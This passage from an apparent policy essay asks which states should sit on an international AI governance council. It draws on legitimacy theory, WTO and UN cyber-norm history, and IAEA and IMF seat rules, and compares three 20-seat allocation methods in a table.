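Keohane and Nye think the club was a great success for cooperation and that this success undermined it. Trade grew until ordinary people noticed its effects. Developing countries wanted a part in making the rules, companies and campaigners wanted to be heard, and democratic standards spread to more countries. After the Seattle conference, India's commerce minister complained that more than 100 countries had been left out of the consultations there.

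But governments like India's wanted to join the club rather than abolish it, and they led the opposition to giving environment ministers or campaigners a place. Widening a negotiation can therefore mean admitting more governments or more kinds of people, and a government that asks for a seat may not want its own citizens to watch. Cabrera (2007) is more concerned with citizens and argues for "democratic symmetry", under which people affected by WTO rules should have a say that matches the reach of those rules. That might one day mean an assembly like the European Parliament.

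### When consent is not enough

Buchanan and Keohane (2006) argue in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* that state consent is not enough to make an institution legitimate. A lawyer's reply to Djibouti that it chose to join the WTO would therefore be too weak. Many governments do not represent their people, so their consent cannot give an institution authority they lack themselves. A democracy's consent also counts for less if staying out would do it too much harm, and they cite Steinberg's account of the Uruguay Round on this point. They would not require every state to consent, because that would give tyrannies a veto, and they do not require world democracy, because no world electorate exists.

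Their own standard has three parts. An institution should not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating basic human rights. It should provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide significantly better. Its conduct should match its own procedures and goals. The more fully it meets this standard, the stronger its claim to be obeyed. They also presume that an institution is illegitimate if democratic states that respect rights do not continue to consent to it.

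Because outsiders often can't tell whether an institution meets these conditions, it has to publish information, explain its controversial decisions and let people without any formal role question whom it answers to. The World Bank has traditionally answered very well to its largest donors, but answering to some group is not enough.

MIRI's proposed two-member council of the United States and China would do well on benefit if it prevented a catastrophe that no other arrangement could. It would do badly on openness, because either member could veto an inspection of itself. The Green Room also does badly on openness, however good its texts are, because it keeps no official minutes. The US-China dialogue has not yet made rules for anybody else, so the legitimacy standard hardly applies to it.

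The weak point of this standard is the term "feasible alternative". Washington and Djibouti would disagree about what is feasible, and Buchanan and Keohane offer no judge to settle the disagreement. They reply that good information at least lets people argue about feasibility properly. They also point out that weak states generally have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than from the same states dominating one, which critics of the WTO tend to miss. The American rule on remote access to chips is an example, since Thailand did not have even a nominal vote on it.

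### Does a fair process make states comply?

Inclusion would matter even to a government that cared only about results if states were more likely to follow rules they had helped to make. The best-known argument of this kind comes from the lawyer Thomas Franck, in *Fairness in International Law and Institutions*. He divides fairness into distributive justice, which is about who gets what, and legitimacy, which he describes as "right process". A rule that looks legitimate "pulls" states towards compliance, and he names four properties that strengthen the pull:

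- *Determinacy*: the text makes clear what it requires.
- *Symbolic validation*: the rule carries marks of authority, such as ritual or long use.
- *Coherence*: it treats like cases alike, and any exceptions follow a general principle.
- *Adherence*: it fits the community's accepted rules about how to make rules.

These tests are useful for judging an AI agreement. A ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations is far more determinate than a promise that humans will be "involved" in military decisions. An agreement that let existing frontier developers keep their models but stopped everyone else from building them would have a problem with coherence, because having built them first is a weak principle for treating developers differently.

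Franck's evidence comes mostly from legal cases. In the 1980s Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, partly over the mining of its harbours. The United States had accepted the court's jurisdiction but kept the right to decide for itself which disputes were domestic and so outside the court's reach. Invoking that right would have ended the case. But "domestic" is a determinate word, and American lawyers did not want to tell the judges that mining another country's harbours was a domestic matter, so they used other arguments and lost.

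The case shows that a clear word can limit what a government is willing to argue, but it is weaker evidence about whether governments obey. The United States withdrew before the final hearings, and after the judgment it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

Franck also relies on research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who interviewed residents of Chicago about why they obey the law. People who thought the authorities were legitimate were more likely to obey, however likely they thought they were to get caught. A laboratory experiment by the economists Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman isolated the effect of voting on a rule. In a cooperation game, a rule that penalised selfish choices raised cooperation about 40% more when the players had voted for it than when a computer had imposed it.

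That is decent evidence about people, but it isn't clear how much carries over to states. The diplomats who negotiate a rule are rarely the officials who enforce it, and a new government may feel no attachment to what the last one agreed. Comparing treaties doesn't settle the question, because governments that help to write a rule can weaken it until it requires only what they would have done anyway.

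The evidence from other agreements that including states makes them comply is weak. India helped to draft the Non-Proliferation Treaty and refused to join it, while countries that had no part in writing the Financial Action Task Force's standards changed their laws after it listed them. There is rather more evidence that excluding governments makes them refuse to agree in the first place, as African ministers did in Seattle, but this helps only outsiders whose agreement the organisers need.

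### The case for a few and the case for everyone

The first argument for small groups is that they can reach agreement faster. Twenty governments form 190 pairs, and any pair may have a dispute to settle before a deal is possible. The 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528 pairs. Frustration with the UN climate talks produced a literature on small-group negotiation, which Falkner (2015) surveys. David Victor praised agreements built around the core interests of a smaller number of countries. Moisés Naím complained of "a flawed obsession with multilateralism", and Anthony Brenton wanted a handful of "Climate Great Powers" to look for bargains that the full meeting could not reach.

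The argument is stronger for frontier AI than for the climate, because the ability to do harm is more concentrated. Most of the world's compute is in two countries, and an agreement on frontier training that lacked either of them would be nearly worthless, however many other states signed it.

Those who want a wide group argue that those who are bound should be heard, as the Philippine delegate said in the debate on Resolution 1540. They also worry that if only a few states restrict a dangerous activity, it can move to a country that never agreed to stop it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council in September that AI operating outside human control is a danger that "none can contain alone", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

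The number of signatories a rule needs depends on what it regulates. Only a few countries can currently host a frontier training run, so a rule on such runs could work with a few signatures. A rule against using downloaded models to write malicious software would need nearly every state, since one uncooperative country is enough to shelter the people doing it. As developers learn to train the same model with fewer chips, a rule on training will need more signatures too, so a group that is large enough today will be too small in a few years unless it can add members.

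The principle doesn't depend on the rule in this way, but it requires less, since somebody who ought to be heard does not necessarily deserve a veto. It also guards against a danger that Keohane and Nye's essay *Governance in a globalizing world* points out. A small group's agreement can leave outsiders worse off by changing their situation, until they join on terms worse than what they had before the negotiations. The countries that lost the old GATT in 1995 were in this position.

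A seat may still change very little if the agenda leaves out what the invited state most wants to discuss. *The High Stakes of WTO Reform* (Gathii, 2006) reviews a book by Fatoumata Jawara and Aileen Kwa based on interviews with trade officials from 33 missions. After Cancún, Pascal Lamy, then the EU's trade commissioner, called the WTO "a medieval organization" and blamed its procedures. Gathii agrees that the procedures were bad. At the 2001 conference, for instance, French-speaking delegates had no interpretation or translated documents. But he thinks better procedures could not resolve the WTO's legitimacy crisis while its rules opened trade in industry and services much further than trade in farm goods. An AI council might make the same mistake if it gave African governments seats but discussed only the dangers of frontier models, when many of those governments want to discuss access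 to compute.

### Two groups and the same eleven norms

The United Nations has tried both a small group and an open one to discuss how states should behave in cyberspace. The Secretary-General convened the first small group, a Group of Governmental Experts, in 2004. It and its successors had 15 to 25 members, always including experts from the five permanent members of the Security Council, and worked in private and by consensus. The group's 2015 report set out 11 voluntary norms, which the General Assembly endorsed. They include that states should not attack each other's critical infrastructure or knowingly let wrongdoers operate from their territory.

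The next group failed in 2017. Its members deadlocked over self-defence and the laws of war, according to The Indian Express column. Cuba's expert objected publicly that the draft would help states to justify military responses to cyberattacks. In 2018 the General Assembly set up both a working group open to all UN members, which Russia had proposed, and a new expert group, which the United States had proposed. Both reported in 2021 and reaffirmed the same 11 norms.

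The size of the group may still affect the result. The open group was not an independent test, because it started from a text that the experts had written and the General Assembly had already endorsed. It could add the agreement of governments that had never had an expert in the room. Small groups don't always agree faster, since 25 experts failed to agree in 2017.

The cyber talks offer discouraging evidence on compliance. In December 2015, a few months after the norms appeared, hackers cut off electricity to many homes in Ukraine. Russia had an expert in the group that wrote the norm against such attacks, and American prosecutors later charged officers of Russian military intelligence over this one.

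The Indian Express columnist draws two lessons for AI: norms by consensus are possible only when the main adversaries take part, and a ten-year process is too slow for a technology that changes every few months. The cyber talks do at least have a permanent mechanism now, which first met in New York in July 2026. China submitted a position paper at that meeting (Tao and Sun, 2026, *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN*). The mechanism is open to every member state, but its results are still not binding.

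### What the governments want

At the Security Council in September, Michael Kratsios defended Washington's rejection of central control of AI. He said that Americans' elected representatives will make rules for Americans and that other governments should do the same for their own people, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. This is an argument from input legitimacy, and it counts against any council whose members voters cannot remove.

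Buchanan and Keohane would reply that a democratic government answers to its own citizens and tends to disregard foreigners' interests. The US government's own conduct is also hard to reconcile with the argument, since its rule on remote access applies to companies in Bangkok.

China objects to exclusive groups. At the same session, its ambassador, Fu Cong, rejected "banding together into a petty us-versus-them clique", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He had already warned at a UN meeting on sharing AI skills that AI must not become a "game" for a few wealthy countries, Global Times reported in *China calls for preventing AI from becoming ‘a game’*. China does not oppose international oversight within the United Nations, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

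Many developing countries like this message. *The Global South deserves a say in AI governance* (2026), an opinion piece from the Chinese state news agency ECNS, notes that 143 countries co-sponsored China's 2024 resolution on building AI capacity. It says that poorer countries want computing power, trained people and "an equal say in the rules". Beijing has given up little by supporting this so far. No UN body on AI has any power over Chinese laboratories, China has a veto in the Security Council, and it is willing to talk to Washington alone.

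According to The Tribune, the leaders who signed the call for control of frontier AI asked the United Nations to consider a shared oversight body that could set standards, verify compliance and call governments together when an AI system crosses a capability threshold. Their model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Such a body is probably their best chance of a say over American and Chinese laboratories.

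India has not signed this call or any agreement with Washington and Beijing, though it belongs to Pax Silica. The Tribune's columnist complains that the two powers have built "a private room for themselves", and that their channel "does nothing to verify, standardise or include". The fear is that talks about avoiding accidents will gradually become rules for everyone else. India also suspects that safety rules could preserve the present capability gap. The Indian Express columnist therefore wants India to join any open framework but make its support for oversight conditional on fair access to compute and models.

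### How other bodies allot their seats

Keohane (2006), in *The Contingent Legitimacy of Multilateralism*, calls an organisation truly multilateral if it is open to all states that meet specified criteria. A meeting whose host chooses the guests doesn't fit that definition, however many states are invited. Even under open criteria, whoever sets them largely decides which states become members.

The IAEA's board has 35 governors, chosen in two ways. Each year the outgoing board designates the ten member states most advanced in atomic technology, including the production of raw materials such as uranium. It then adds the most advanced member state from any of eight world regions not represented among the ten. In practice this makes about 13. All the member states elect the other 22 for two-year terms, with a fixed number from most regions. Each governor has one vote and none has a veto. The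 board can still make hard decisions. In February 2006 it voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council.

The board has sometimes treated "most advanced" as a political judgment rather than a technical one. In 1977 it designated Egypt instead of South Africa because of apartheid, although South Africa had by far the most advanced nuclear industry in Africa.

Every IMF member is represented on its board, but often by a shared director, since the board has 25 directors for 191 countries. The United States, China, Japan, Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Saudi Arabia each have their own, and the rest form constituencies that choose a director together. A country's votes depend mainly on its financial contribution, which is based on a formula that gives GDP the most weight. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, enough to block the most important decisions, which need 85%.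 A director has to cast all of a constituency's votes the same way, so a member that disagrees with its group has the same problem as a WTO member that disagrees with its coalition coordinator. Until 2024, two directors represented nearly all of sub-Saharan Africa.

Reformers have tried to bring something similar to the WTO. Patel lists three proposals:

- Schott and Watal suggested a steering committee of 20 members in 2000, with seats allotted by value of trade and by region. It would have turned the Green Room into a formal body.
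- Blackhurst and Hartridge wanted a consultative board on similar criteria, which could make recommendations but had no executive powers.
- A 2005 report on the WTO's future, known as the Sutherland Report, proposed a group of up to 30 senior officials, convened by the Director-General to give political guidance.

WTO members adopted none of them. One likely reason is that countries left off a published list would have to agree to their own exclusion, while a delegation left out of one Green Room meeting can still hope to be invited to the next.

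The two-track plan for AI summits would face a similar difficulty. Velasco and colleagues would also include the leading AI companies in the advanced AI track, as observers if only countries can be members. Companies could then attend discussions that most governments could not.

### Twenty seats on an AI council

Suppose governments created an AI council with 20 seats, one per country, and had to choose between three methods of filling them. The GDP column in the table lists the 20 largest economies in 2025. The compute column, which is meant to list the 20 countries that host the most AI chips, is much less certain. Public estimates are reasonably good for the United States and China but miss many sites elsewhere, so the other 18 names are guesses. Listing Sweden instead of Norway, for example, would be just as defensible.

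The last column uses a scaled-down version of the IAEA's method. The council first includes the three states most advanced in AI, assumed to be the United States, China and the United Kingdom. It then adds the most advanced state from each of the five IAEA regions not yet represented, assumed to be Brazil, Russia, South Africa, India and Singapore. Another 12 seats are elected, based on the IAEA's regional quotas, scaled down. Taiwan does not appear in any column because it is not a UN member.

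| Region | By GDP | By compute | By the IAEA method |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 2: United States, Canada | 2: United States, Canada | 1: United States |
| Latin America | 2: Brazil, Mexico | 1: Brazil | 4: Brazil, 3 elected |
| Western Europe | 7: Germany, United Kingdom, France, Italy, Spain, Turkey, Netherlands | 6: United Kingdom, France, Germany, Netherlands, Ireland, Norway | 3: United Kingdom, 2 elected |
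| Eastern Europe | 2: Russia, Poland | 0 | 3: Russia, 2 elected |
| Africa | 0 | 0 | 3: South Africa, 2 elected |
| Middle East and South Asia | 2: India, Saudi Arabia | 3: India, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | 2: India, 1 elected |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | 2: Indonesia, Australia | 5: Australia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | 2: Singapore, 1 elected |
| Far East | 3: China, Japan, South Korea | 3: China, Japan, South Korea | 2: China, 1 elected |

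Allocating the council's seats by compute instead of GDP would replace Italy, Russia, Spain, Mexico, Turkey and Poland with Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates, Ireland and Norway. Several of the newcomers would lose their seats if the council counted chips by owner instead of location, since American companies own many of the chips in countries such as Ireland and Malaysia.

China would have good reason to refuse the GDP list, because the United States, its NATO allies, Japan, South Korea and Australia would hold 13 of the 20 seats. Allocating seats in proportion to compute would be even more lopsided. Based on Epoch AI's figures for compute shares, the United States would get 14 seats, China two and the rest of the world four.

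Only the IAEA method gives Africa any seats, and Kenya could win one for two years at a time. Canada does worst under this method, which reserves no elected seats for North America, so Canada could get in only by ranking among the top three in the world. Germany and the Netherlands would have to compete with the rest of Western Europe for two seats, while Japan and South Korea would have to compete for one.

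This is a practical problem as well as a matter of pride, because the chip supply depends on the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and they could stay away. The IAEA's statute suggests a solution, since it counts countries that produce uranium as advanced in nuclear technology. An AI council could likewise designate countries that make memory chips and chip-making machines. But each seat it gave them would leave one fewer for election, which is the only way most African and Latin American governments can get in.

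The United States, China, the United Kingdom, India and Brazil are the five countries with a guaranteed seat under all three methods. India, whose commentators worry about a private negotiation between two countries, would therefore gain from almost any published criteria. Kenya would gain from only one of the three methods.
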